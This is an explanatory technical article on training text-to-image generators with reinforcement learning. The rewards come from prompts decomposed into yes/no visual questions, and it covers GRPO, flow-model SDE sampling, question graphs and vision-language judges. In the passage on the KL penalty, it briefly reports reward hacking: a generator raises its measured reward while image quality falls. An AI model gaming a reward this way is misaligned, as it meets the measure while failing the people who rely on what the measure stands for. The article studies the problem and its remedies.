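# Breaking text-to-image prompts into checkable visual questions as rewards for reinforcement learning

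## How does a reward train an image generator?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs that start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Their pictures often look convincing but don't match the prompt. They may show three cats instead of two, swap the colours of a car and a door, or garble the letters on a shop sign. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) listed counts, colours and combinations of several objects among the known weaknesses of generators at the time. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still described complex scenes and written text as common failures.

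Faithfulness is how fully an image contains what its prompt asks for, regardless of how good it looks. Reinforcement learning can improve it after ordinary training. The generator produces images, a scoring procedure gives each one a score (the reward), and an update to the network makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable. What the generator learns therefore depends on how the images are scored. The approach described here splits the prompt into small requirements, checks whether the image meets each one, and uses the share of requirements met as the reward.

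### One prompt through the loop

A decomposer, which is a language model or a template program, turns a prompt into a list of questions. For the prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue book", the questions are: Is there a mug? Are there exactly two mugs? Are the mugs red? Is there a book? Is the book blue? Are the mugs to the left of the book? Some questions make sense only if the answer to another is "yes". For example, asking whether the book is blue makes sense only if there is a book. A list with such prerequisites forms a question graph.

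The generator then makes a group of images from this one prompt, starting each from different random noise. Each image, together with the denoising steps that produced it, is a rollout. A checker is whatever decides whether an image meets a requirement. It goes through the list for every image, and the share of "yes" answers is that image's question-based reward. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24 images, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

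| Image in the group | Requirements met | Reward | Group-relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red mugs left of a blue book | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Three red mugs left of a blue book | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | +0.45 |
| Two blue mugs left of a red book | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | −0.45 |
| Two red mugs and no book | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | −1.34 |

The last column is the image's reward minus the group's mean (0.75 here), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.19). The update makes the denoising steps behind the correct image much more probable, those behind the three-mug image slightly more probable, and those behind the other two less probable. The three-mug image is wrong, but its steps still become more probable because its reward is above the group's mean. As the generator improves, the mean rises, and the same image would later score below it. The updated generator then produces new groups of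 images for other prompts, and the cycle repeats, usually for thousands of updates.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues ran a loop of this kind on two recent generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). Before training, a Gemini model broke 10,000 training prompts into 182,000 questions, about 18 per prompt. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered the applicable questions during training. The share of positive answers was one part of a larger reward.

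Three kinds of checker recur in this work. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. It is called a VLM judge when it checks a requirement by answering a question in ordinary language about the image, a task known as visual question answering. An object detector is a narrower network that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels its category, so a program can count the boxes or compare their positions. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the lettering in an image into a string of characters, which a program can compare with the words the prompt asked for.

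### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To see how a score on a finished picture can change a network, one needs to know what the network does at each step. Training begins from real pictures and ruins them. In the version of flow matching that Liu and colleagues describe, a noised picture is a simple blend,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the real picture, $x_1$ is pure random noise, and $t$ runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction from picture to noise. To generate a new picture, a sampler starts from noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly moves a small distance against the predicted velocity until it reaches $t=0$. A diffusion model learns from noised pictures in much the same way. Its classic sampler, however, adds a little fresh noise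 at every step, so that each step is a random draw from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the network's prediction.

Most reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the model would produce its output. This probability is impractical to compute for a whole image because a very large number of denoising paths could have led to it. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, as Fan and colleagues did independently the same year. Each step is a Gaussian draw, so its probability has an exact formula. The sequence of steps is treated as a Markov decision process, a standard description of sequential choice. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The generator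 is the policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the checker examines the finished image.

The basic update follows from this. Write $c$ for the prompt, $\theta$ for the network's weights, $R$ for the reward of the finished image, and $p_t$ as shorthand for $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$, the probability of one step, with steps counted down from $T$ to 0. The direction in which to change the weights is then

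$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_t\Big].$$

For each sampled image, the algorithm computes the change in the model's weights that would make every denoising step that produced the image more probable. It multiplies that change by the image's reward and averages the results over many images. Black and colleagues compared this with a simpler alternative, ordinary diffusion training in which high-reward samples count more. The step-by-step method reached higher rewards on all three of their test objectives, two based on file size and one on an aesthetic score.

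A drawback of the scheme is that all steps share the same reward. If the early steps, which form the layout, produce the wrong number of mugs, the later steps that correctly color them red are penalized equally. Only averaging over many images separates the effects of good steps from those of bad ones.

### The group-relative advantage and the GRPO objective

Raw rewards make a poor training signal, because prompts differ in difficulty. A reward of 0.8 may be a triumph for a prompt with eighteen requirements and a disappointment for "a photo of a dog". Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the language-model project DeepSeekMath, handles this by grading each sample only against others from the same prompt. For a group of $G$ images with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of image $i$ is

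$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate the expected reward. Using the group mean instead saves memory. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator so that the division does not fail when all rewards in the group are nearly equal (*OR Else*, 2026).

If all the images generated for a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. This happens with prompts that the generator always gets right and with those it always gets entirely wrong. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies prompts that it always gets wrong as a main cause of stalled training on hard tasks. Partial credit helps because a group with no fully correct image can still contain some images that meet four requirements and others that meet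 two. Training on other prompts can also help. Black and colleagues' original model never succeeded on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and they attributed the later improvement to transfer from easier prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates the advantages in groups with little variation, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for language models. Suppose three of four images meet five of the six requirements and one meets all six. That image leads by a single answer out of 24, yet its advantage is +1.73, more than the correct image earned in the table above. If the VLM judge got that answer wrong, the update reinforces the image just as strongly. One proposed remedy is to drop the division, though this weakens the signal from prompts where attempts rarely succeed.

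GRPO then places the advantage in an objective that limits how far one update can go. Sampling is expensive, so it pays to take several update steps on the same group of images, but after the first step the network is no longer the one that produced them. The method keeps track of this with a ratio,

$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i\mid x_t^i,c)},$$

the probability that the current network gives to step $t$ of image $i$, divided by the probability under the network that drew the image. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts, of

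$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

The sums average over the $G$ images and the $T$ denoising steps. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developers choose. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a step with a positive advantage brings no further gain beyond a 20 per cent increase, and lowering the probability of a step with a negative advantage brings none beyond a 20 per cent decrease. The minimum leaves the penalty unclipped when an update has moved a step's probability in the wrong direction. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) traces this clipping to an earlier algorithm,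 Proximal Policy Optimization, and says it is meant to prevent overly large updates.

### The KL penalty

The last term of the objective keeps the trained generator close to the original one. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the steps of the current generator, $\pi_\theta$, with those of a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the difference. Clipping limits each update relative to the one before it, but many small updates could still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty limits how far the generator moves from the original over the whole of training.

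Ideally, one would measure the divergence between the two models' finished images. Fan and colleagues point out that this has no closed formula, but they prove that it never exceeds the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, so penalising the sum also restrains drift in the finished images. The divergence at each step is easy to compute. When both models draw from Gaussians of the same width, it is the squared distance between their predicted centres, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

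The penalty is needed because a checker examines only part of what makes a picture good. None of the six questions about mugs and books covers blurred edges or plastic-looking surfaces, so a generator can get worse in these respects without lowering its reward. Liu and colleagues trained the same generator with and without the penalty, using a reward for object counts, colours and positions. Both versions reached the same task score, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and stayed at 4.01 with it. Such damage is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. However, training with the penalty takes longer to reach the same reward.

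### Giving a flow model something to explore

All of this assumes that each denoising step is a random draw. For flow models, the dominant design in recent image generation, it is not. Their sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE),

$$dx_t = v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt,$$

which fixes the next image completely once the current one is known. The same starting noise always yields the same picture. Liu and colleagues identify two problems with this. The ratio $\rho$ needs a probability for each step, and under deterministic sampling that probability becomes expensive to compute. The graver problem is exploration. Reinforcement learning works by trying variations and reinforcing those that score well, and along a deterministic path there are no variations to try. Only the initial noise differs between the images of a group.

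Their solution was to replace the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise at each step. Noise alone would spoil the pictures, because at every stage the network expects an image with a particular amount of noise in it. The SDE therefore contains a correction:

$$dx_t = \Big[v_\theta(x_t,t) + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dW_t.$$

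Here $dW_t$ is a small random shock and $\sigma_t$ is its strength. The term with $\sigma_t^2$ is the correction. Liu and colleagues derived it by requiring the distribution of half-finished images to change over time in the same way under the ODE and under a general SDE. Random shocks spread the images out, so the correction pulls them back towards regions where images are more common. The direction of that pull, known as the score, normally requires a network trained for the purpose. For these flow models, it can be calculated from the velocity with simple algebra, so the existing network is enough.

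The result is an SDE with the same marginals as the ODE. At each noise level, both give the same distribution of images, but the SDE makes each image's path random. The match is exact for infinitely small steps and approximate for the finite steps used in practice. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so the ratio and the KL penalty are easy to compute.

Liu and colleagues set the noise level to $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried several values of $a$. With $a = 0.1$, the generator explored little and the reward rose slowly. A value of 0.7 worked well, and 1.0 brought no further gain. Even larger values ruined the images, so the reward fell to zero and training failed.

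They also found that training does not require good images. Their generator normally takes 40 denoising steps, but using 10 during training made it more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. Ten-step images show colour drift and blurred detail. Liu and colleagues explain that they still work because the advantage is relative. All images in a group are degraded alike, so comparing them is still informative. Training on ten-step images seems safer for prompts that specify a count than for those that depend on fine detail, such as small lettering, which the checker may be unable to read in any image in the group.

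### Training on the forward process

Even with fewer steps the method is costly. Zhang and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO-style training often takes thousands of GPU hours, partly because it discards every group of images after use. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, took a different route that does without step probabilities altogether. Their method works on the forward process, the one that adds noise to finished pictures, just as ordinary training does. The generator draws a group of images, the checker scores them, and each reward becomes a weight $q$ between 0 and 1: half, plus half of the reward's distance from the group mean after dividing by a scaling factor and clipping to the range from −1 to 1. With a scaling factor of 0.25, the four images of mugs and books would receive weights of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The method then adds noise to each finished image and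 minimises

$$q\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-q)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the true velocity for that noised image, $v^{+}$ is the old network's prediction shifted towards the new network's, and $v^{-}$ is the old prediction shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. An image with weight 1 draws the new network towards reproducing it, and an image with weight 0 pushes the network away. At a weight of exactly one half the two effects cancel, and the best choice is to leave the old prediction alone. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part that pushes away from bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once. Because the update uses only finished images and their weights, any sampler will do, including the deterministic one, and there are no paths to store. In their own head-to-head tests the method was between 3 and 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Ban and colleagues chose it for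 their training in 2026.

### Why the checker can be a black box

In every formula above, the reward is a number that multiplies something else. Using these formulas doesn't require knowing how the reward would change if a pixel changed slightly, so the checker need not be differentiable. The rival approach, reward backpropagation, does require this, because it sends a gradient from the score back through the scoring model and the denoising steps into the generator. Zheng and colleagues call it highly effective, but it works only with differentiable rewards, and long denoising chains exhaust memory and make the gradients unstable. Fan and colleagues decided against computing gradients through the denoising chain for the same reasons.

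This freedom is close to essential for question-based rewards. The number of boxes a detector draws and the number of wrong letters in a sign change only in whole steps, and a written "yes" or "no" has no gradient either. A judge that runs on another company's servers returns an answer but no gradients. Black and colleagues even trained a generator on the file size of its images after JPEG compression, rewarding smaller files in one experiment and larger files in another.

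The same work contains an early form of the approach this report covers. Black and colleagues gave each generated image to LLaVA, a vision-language model, with the question "what is happening in this image?" The reward was the similarity between LLaVA's description and the prompt. They remarked that any other question could be used instead, and that a language model could write suitable questions from the prompt.

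### What one overall score can miss

A single similarity score would be simpler than a list of questions. The usual one comes from CLIP, a model that converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption rather than the captions of other pictures. Detecting mugs and a book is enough to tell a photograph of them from one of a beach. Training rarely includes a competing caption that differs only in having the colours swapped, so it does little to teach CLIP which colour belongs to which object. "Two red mugs and a blue book" and "two blue mugs and a red book" contain the same words, and a picture of either can score well against both. CLIP has much the same difficulty telling two mugs from three.

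A preference reward is a single score from a model trained on human choices between images. PickScore, a widely used example, reflects both agreement with the prompt and visual quality, so an attractive picture of three mugs may well outscore a dull picture of the two requested. Ban and colleagues, who trained such a model on about five million votes, describe preference supervision as largely insensitive to whether every requested object is present, because votes seldom depend on it. The share of "yes" answers also reaches the generator as a single number, but a wrong count in the mug example removes one sixth of the reward however attractive the picture is.

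Zheng and colleagues measured this trade-off in a published Flow-GRPO model. Training on PickScore had raised the generator's PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50, but its score on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions, fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its accuracy at rendering text rose from 0.59 to 0.68, so the preference reward improved one kind of faithfulness while another declined.

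## How is a prompt turned into questions?

The decomposer determines what a generator can be rewarded for. If a prompt asks for a blue teapot and the decomposer leaves out the colour, a green teapot gets the same reward as a blue one, however good the checker is. In most methods, the decomposer receives only the prompt. It runs once per prompt, before training, and the training program reuses the stored list of questions for every image made from that prompt. The checker's mistakes on single images may average out over many images, but a mistake in the list affects every image made from that prompt.

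### Eight questions from one prompt

A decomposer might turn the prompt "two red mugs to the left of a blue teapot, beside a sign that says OPEN" into eight questions, each covering one requirement.

| No. | Question | Kind of requirement | Words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a mug? | Object | mugs |
| 2 | Are there exactly two mugs? | Count | two |
| 3 | Are the mugs red? | Attribute | red |
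| 4 | Is there a teapot? | Object | teapot |
| 5 | Is the teapot blue? | Attribute | blue |
| 6 | Are the mugs to the left of the teapot? | Spatial relation | to the left of |
| 7 | Is there a sign? | Object | a sign |
| 8 | Does the sign read "OPEN"? | Written text | says OPEN |

In the question graph, an arrow runs from each question to the ones that depend on it:

```
1 mug present ─────┬──> 2 exactly two mugs
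                   ├──> 3 mugs red
                   └──> 6 mugs left of teapot <──┐
4 teapot present ──┬─────────────────────────────┘
                   └──> 5 teapot blue
7 sign present ───────> 8 sign reads OPEN
```

Questions 1, 4 and 7 have no prerequisite, while question 6 requires both a mug and a teapot. Some scoring rules give an image no credit for a question whose prerequisite it fails, so the arrows affect the reward. In this graph, the question about the mugs' colour requires a mug but not exactly two, so a picture of three red mugs can still earn credit for colour. With an extra arrow from question 2 to question 3, the picture would lose that credit under those rules.

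### From questions with answers to a graph of facts

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed an early form of this method, *TIFA*, to evaluate generators rather than train them. A language model picks out the prompt's elements and labels each by type, such as object, count, colour, material or location. For each element, it writes a question and the expected answer. For the mug prompt, one question would be "What colour is the teapot?", with blue, red, green and white as the choices and blue as the expected answer. An image passes if a visual question answering model, looking only at the image, picks the expected answer.

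TIFA also filters the questions before using them. A second language model answers each question from the prompt's text alone, and the program discards the question if this answer differs from the expected one. This removes many questions about things the prompt never mentions, because the text gives no basis for answering them. However, the filter can only delete questions, so it can't add one about the sign if the first model left it out.

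Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (DSG) that question lists of this kind still contained duplicates, invented details and omissions. The answers could also contradict one another. For example, a model might answer that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

In Davidsonian Scene Graph, a language model breaks the prompt into atomic tuples before writing any questions. These tuples are the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. A prompt for two red mugs to the left of a teapot gives tuples such as (mug), (mug, count, 2), (mug, colour, red) and (mug, left of, teapot). The model then writes one question for each tuple and records which other tuples that tuple depends on. The method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose analysis of sentences into simple logical parts inspired it.

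Duplicates and gaps are easier to notice in short tuples than in full sentences, because tuples are easier to compare with one another and with the prompt. The recorded dependencies resolve the contradictions, because a scoring program can ignore a question about the motorcycle's colour if the image has no motorcycle. DSG also words every question so that "yes" means the image meets the requirement. Most of the training methods below do the same, which makes the share of "yes" answers a natural reward.

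### Writing the requirements before the prompt

Both methods extract the requirements from a finished sentence. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) instead chooses the requirements first. Its program fills slots in short template sentences with objects, numbers, colours and positions, and keeps the chosen values as the list of requirements. This way, no model has to interpret the sentence and risk misreading it. However, the templates produce only a narrow range of prompts. They cover single objects, pairs of objects, counts, colours, positions, and colours attached to the right object, but not style, action or written text.

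Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, extended the idea to longer prompts with a system called CompGen. It starts from a scene graph, a diagram of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They wanted control over how hard each training prompt was, so they defined the difficulty of a graph $G$ as

$$\text{Diff}(G) = |O|\cdot\max\!\Big(1,\frac{|A|}{|O|}\Big)\cdot\max\!\Big(1,\frac{|R|}{|O|}\Big),$$

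where $|O|$, $|A|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of objects, attributes and relations. Attributes raise the difficulty only once there are more of them than objects, and the same holds for relations.

To produce a graph of a chosen difficulty, a sampler starts with a few objects and randomly adds or deletes one element at a time. It always accepts a change that brings the difficulty closer to the target range, and sometimes accepts one that moves it further away so that it does not get stuck. The program then fills the graph with concrete objects, attributes and relations from a library that a language model wrote beforehand. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns the graph into a sentence, and the program writes the questions directly from the graph.

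One example from Wang and colleagues contains an apple and a brown dog to the right of a tiny white cat. It has three objects, three attributes and one relation, so its difficulty is 3. The program produces ten questions: three about presence, three about attributes, one about the relation and three about counts. The questions match the graph exactly, but the generator receives only DeepSeek-V3's sentence. If that sentence left out "tiny", the generator would lose reward for a detail it never received. Wang and colleagues therefore require the language model to mention every object and attribute, and they check the sentence afterwards.

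Exact questions can still be stricter than the prompt. One of the count questions is whether there is only one apple. A picture with two apples fails it, although many readers wouldn't take "an apple" to rule out a second.

### Decomposers built for training

Training on real prompts requires a decomposer that reads ordinary language, because people who use image generators don't supply a scene graph. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes its prompts from Arena, a public website where users submit prompts and vote on the resulting images. Gemini 3 Pro turned each prompt into questions, following detailed instructions. Each question had to check one visual attribute and be answerable from the image. Together, the questions had to cover every important detail, starting with the main subject, and add nothing that the prompt didn't mention or imply. The model also had to list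 each question's prerequisites. A question about an attribute had to depend on the object being present, and a question about a relation had to depend on both objects being present.

Ban and colleagues dropped 154 of the 10,000 training prompts because Gemini returned nothing usable for them. The remaining prompts had a median of 17 questions and a maximum of 70. The average was 18.5 questions, about seven of which had no prerequisite, a share close to the three out of eight in the mug example. The longest chain of dependencies for a prompt was usually one or two steps, though in one case it reached seven. Most of these graphs are therefore wide and shallow, with several objects that each have a few attributes.

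The later work on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 used the same method, and Ban and colleagues print two complete graphs from it. One is for a colouring-book page showing a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its 16 questions check separately whether an object is present and whether it is part of the design. "Are the moons part of the mandala?" depends on both the mandala and the moons, so an image with moons floating in a corner gets credit for including them but not for making them part of the pattern. In that work, a language model writes questions about unwanted additions in a separate call.

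In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make the list less dependent on a single attempt. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI model, for ten criteria per query, each with a short label, such as object count or spatial relations, and a description of what to look for. They repeated the query several times and shuffled the order of the aspects in the instructions, because a language model may favour those listed first. They then pooled the results, discarded ambiguous or malformed criteria, and had o4-mini choose the ten most important.

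Repeated queries make omissions less likely, because the model may catch a detail in one attempt that it missed in another. The final cut to ten criteria makes omissions more likely. Ten criteria can cover the eight requirements of the mug prompt and leave two for visual quality, which RubricRL also covers. But a typical Arena prompt has 17 separate requirements, so the model must drop or merge some. A practical advantage of the fixed number is that each criterion is worth a tenth of the reward whatever the prompt.

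Words such as "hot" or "cosy" are another difficulty because they do not name anything a judge can see. *AlphaGRPO* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its decomposer to replace such words with visible evidence, so it writes "Is there steam rising from the cup?" instead of "Is the coffee hot?" The paper uses these questions to train Bagel, a hybrid model that writes text token by token and then makes the picture by flow matching.

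The decomposer works in two stages. It first writes questions about the prompt's content, in ten categories that include counts, actions, viewpoint and things that must be absent. It then uses the objects it found to write questions about quality, in eight categories such as anatomy, lighting and the legibility of text. A filter removes questions it classifies as unsuitable for evaluation. A short prompt can produce many questions. For example, "A blue ship moves through the sky" leads to three questions about content and five about quality.

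In all of these methods, a general-purpose language model follows written instructions. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write the criteria. Given a prompt and two images, the model first writes a few dimensions suited to the prompt (about four on average in its training data), each with a weight and a description of what the scores from 0 to 4 mean. It then scores both images on every dimension and chooses the image with the higher weighted total. Because these are graded scales rather than yes/no questions, a partly correct image can earn partial credit within a single dimension.

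Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the training examples. Given the prompt, both images and the human voter's choice, it wrote a rubric and corresponding scores. Kan and colleagues discarded examples in which the weighted scores contradicted the vote, and RubricRM first learned to imitate the rest. A second stage used reinforcement learning to train only the scoring. The rubric stayed fixed in this stage because the reward compared RubricRM's scores with Gemini's on each dimension, so both had to use the same dimensions. RubricRM therefore learned to write rubrics only by imitation, without any reward for rubric quality.

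A rubric writer that is shown the images and the winner can emphasise whatever the winning image happened to do well, even if the prompt barely mentions it. The question lists described above avoid this problem because the decomposer writes them before any image exists.

### Where the lists go wrong

The prompt places something beside the sign, but none of the eight questions about mugs and a teapot covers this, so an image with the sign on a distant wall would receive full marks. Adding the missing question isn't simple, because it is unclear from the prompt whether the mugs, the teapot or the whole group should be beside the sign. A decomposer has to choose one reading, which may differ from the user's, or leave the detail out.

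Missing questions are hard to notice during training because they produce no scores that could look suspicious. Some omissions are unavoidable because the judge can check only what is visible in the image. The prompt for the mandala page specified 8.5 by 11 inches, 300 dots per inch and a half-inch margin, but Gemini's questions cover only portrait orientation and a visible margin. An image can meet both requirements and still have the wrong resolution.

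The opposite fault is adding requirements that aren't in the prompt, and AlphaGRPO's quality questions contain many of these. For the blue ship, one question is whether the surface shows realistic variation such as paint sheen or weathering. For a prompt about a blue toilet, another is whether the bowl, tank and base are properly formed, although many toilets have no visible tank. For "A cat sits on a couch", one is whether the fur looks like a real cat's. None of these prompts specifies a photographic style, yet a good cartoon would lose reward.

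The steam question has a milder form of the same weakness. Coffee can be hot without visible steam, and a generator trained on such questions may learn to add steam to every hot drink. The alternative is to keep the abstract word and let the judge interpret it. When a user asked for a modern and sophisticated logo, the Arena decomposer produced the question "Does the logo have a sophisticated appearance?" This stays close to the prompt, but two careful judges could easily disagree about the answer. Replacing an abstract word with visible evidence makes the answer more consistent but narrows what the user asked for.

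A compound question checks two requirements but allows only one answer. Gemini was instructed to check one attribute at a time, but for a portrait of the Hindu god Vishnu it wrote a question about "a serene expression with compassionate eyes". An image with the right expression but the wrong eyes gets the same "no" as one that fails on both, so the generator isn't rewarded for the expression.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that counts and positions need questions of their own. They had a language model merge each full question list into at most ten questions, then trained Bagel on the shorter lists. Bagel's GenEval score for counting was 82.5 per cent with the full lists and 71.8 with the merged lists. For positions, the scores were 74.3 and 63.0. Both merged results were below Bagel's scores before training, which were 74.0 for counting and 71.0 for positions. On TIIF-Bench,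 a broader test of how well images follow instructions, the two trained versions scored about the same. Merging shortens the list as well as combining requirements, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

Splitting a prompt too finely can also distort the reward. The same Vishnu prompt specifies eight arms, four from each shoulder, and Gemini wrote one question about the total, one about the left shoulder and one about the right. A single mistake in the number of arms can therefore make up to three answers wrong, while a wrong skin colour affects only one. This extra weight comes from the user's phrasing rather than from a decision that arms matter more than skin. The prompt also describes Vishnu as both standing and sitting on a throne, but Gemini wrote a question only about sitting and left no record of the contradiction.

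Negation makes answers ambiguous when "yes" has to mean success. From "A blue vial is not glowing", AlphaGRPO's decomposer produced "Is the vial not glowing?" If the vial is dark, a person might reply "yes, that's right" or "no, it isn't", and the human writing used to train models contains both kinds of reply. The Arena question "Does the image have no background?" is ambiguous in the same way. TIFA's format avoids the problem because a program can store the plain question "Is the vial glowing?" with "no" as the expected answer.

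Negative questions also need prerequisites more than other questions do. An image with no vial contains no glowing vial, so a judge that reads the negative question literally could answer "yes". Unless the question counts only if a vial is present, the generator can be rewarded for leaving the vial out.

### What happens with a second decomposer

Ban and colleagues tested how much their benchmark, Arena-T2I Hard, depends on the model that decomposes prompts into questions. They had ranked 11 commercial generators on its 310 long, demanding prompts using Gemini 3 Pro's questions. They then had GPT-5.4 decompose all the prompts again and used the same judge to score the images. The generators' average scores under the two sets of questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship, and no generator moved by more than one place in the ranking. However,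 every generator scored 0.05 to 0.09 lower with GPT-5.4's questions.

The comparison covers only the 243 prompts for which both sets of questions could be scored. The number of questions per prompt is also uncertain. Ban and colleagues report about 10 for Gemini and about 43 for GPT-5.4 in this test, but elsewhere they report an average of 30.8 for Gemini on the full set of 310 prompts.

The result is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on Gemini's choice of questions. The generators' average scores range widely, from 0.52 to 0.87 under Gemini's questions, and averaging over hundreds of prompts evens out many differences between individual question lists. The result is much weaker evidence that the questions are correct, because two language models can overlook the same detail or misread the same phrase, and their questions would then produce similar scores despite the mistake.

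Ban and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the greater number of questions that each image has to satisfy. But the score is the share of questions an image satisfies, so extra questions lower it only if images fail them more often than the original ones. GPT-5.4 may have found real details that Gemini missed and that generators find difficult. It may also have invented requirements that a faithful image need not meet. Either would lower every score, and the test does not show how much each contributed. In both cases, a score of 0.80 can't be interpreted without knowing which decomposer wrote the questions.

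For training, agreement on individual prompts matters more than agreement on averages, because the group-relative advantage compares images made from the same prompt. When Ban and colleagues compared the scores of the 11 generators one prompt at a time, the average correlation between the two decomposers was only 0.67. The two question lists therefore often rank the same prompt's images differently. Agreement could be even lower within a training group, because its images all come from one generator and probably differ less than images from 11 different generators.

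A person would have to check whether the questions are correct by reading each prompt beside its list and marking what is missing, invented or unclear. The closest thing in *Arena-T2I Hard* is a test of VLM judges, in which an annotator answered 1,810 questions about 100 images and marked 37 of the questions, about 2 per cent, as irrelevant. That label covers questions that do not apply to the image or that nobody could answer from it. It doesn't cover omissions, and an invented requirement that is easy to check against the image would receive a "yes" or a "no" instead of being marked irrelevant. Ban and colleagues list the lack of a human audit of the faithfulness questions among the limitations of their later training work.

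## How does a vision-language model answer the questions?

A vision-language model turns the image and the question into vectors of numbers, then computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could begin its reply. Asked whether two mugs are to the left of a book, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.60, "no" 0.20, and other openings such as "The" or "It" a combined 0.20.

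The simplest way to use these numbers is to keep the most probable answer and discard the rest. *TIFA* (2023) does this with its multiple-choice questions, so an image's score is the share of questions on which the judge's pick matches the expected answer,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat a_i = a_i\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat a_i$ is the judge's answer and $a_i$ the expected one. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Hard answers of this kind treat a "yes" at 0.51 and a "yes" at 0.99 alike.

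### The yes-probability

A graded score keeps that difference. The usual version compares "yes" only with "no":

$$s = \frac{P_{\text{yes}}}{P_{\text{yes}}+P_{\text{no}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two tokens before it converts them into probabilities. In the example, $s = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. The right-hand form shows that $s$ depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, because the terms for all other tokens cancel. Huang and colleagues used $s$ to train Bagel.

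Some methods skip the division. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the total probability of the different spellings of "yes" as the score, so the same judge would give 0.60. Any probability that goes to other replies then lowers the score. Dividing removes this penalty for a judge that tends to begin its replies with "The", but it can also hide a failure to answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02, "no" has 0.01 and a refusal has the rest, the divided score is still 0.67.

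### One question about the whole prompt

The yes-probability doesn't require a list of questions. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the entire prompt into a single template. For the mug prompt, the question would be: Does this figure show "two red mugs to the left of a blue book"? Please answer yes or no. Their metric, VQAScore, is the undivided probability of "Yes",

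$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t) = P\big(\text{Yes}\mid i,\,q(t)\big),$$

where $i$ is the image, $t$ the prompt and $q(t)$ the question made from it.

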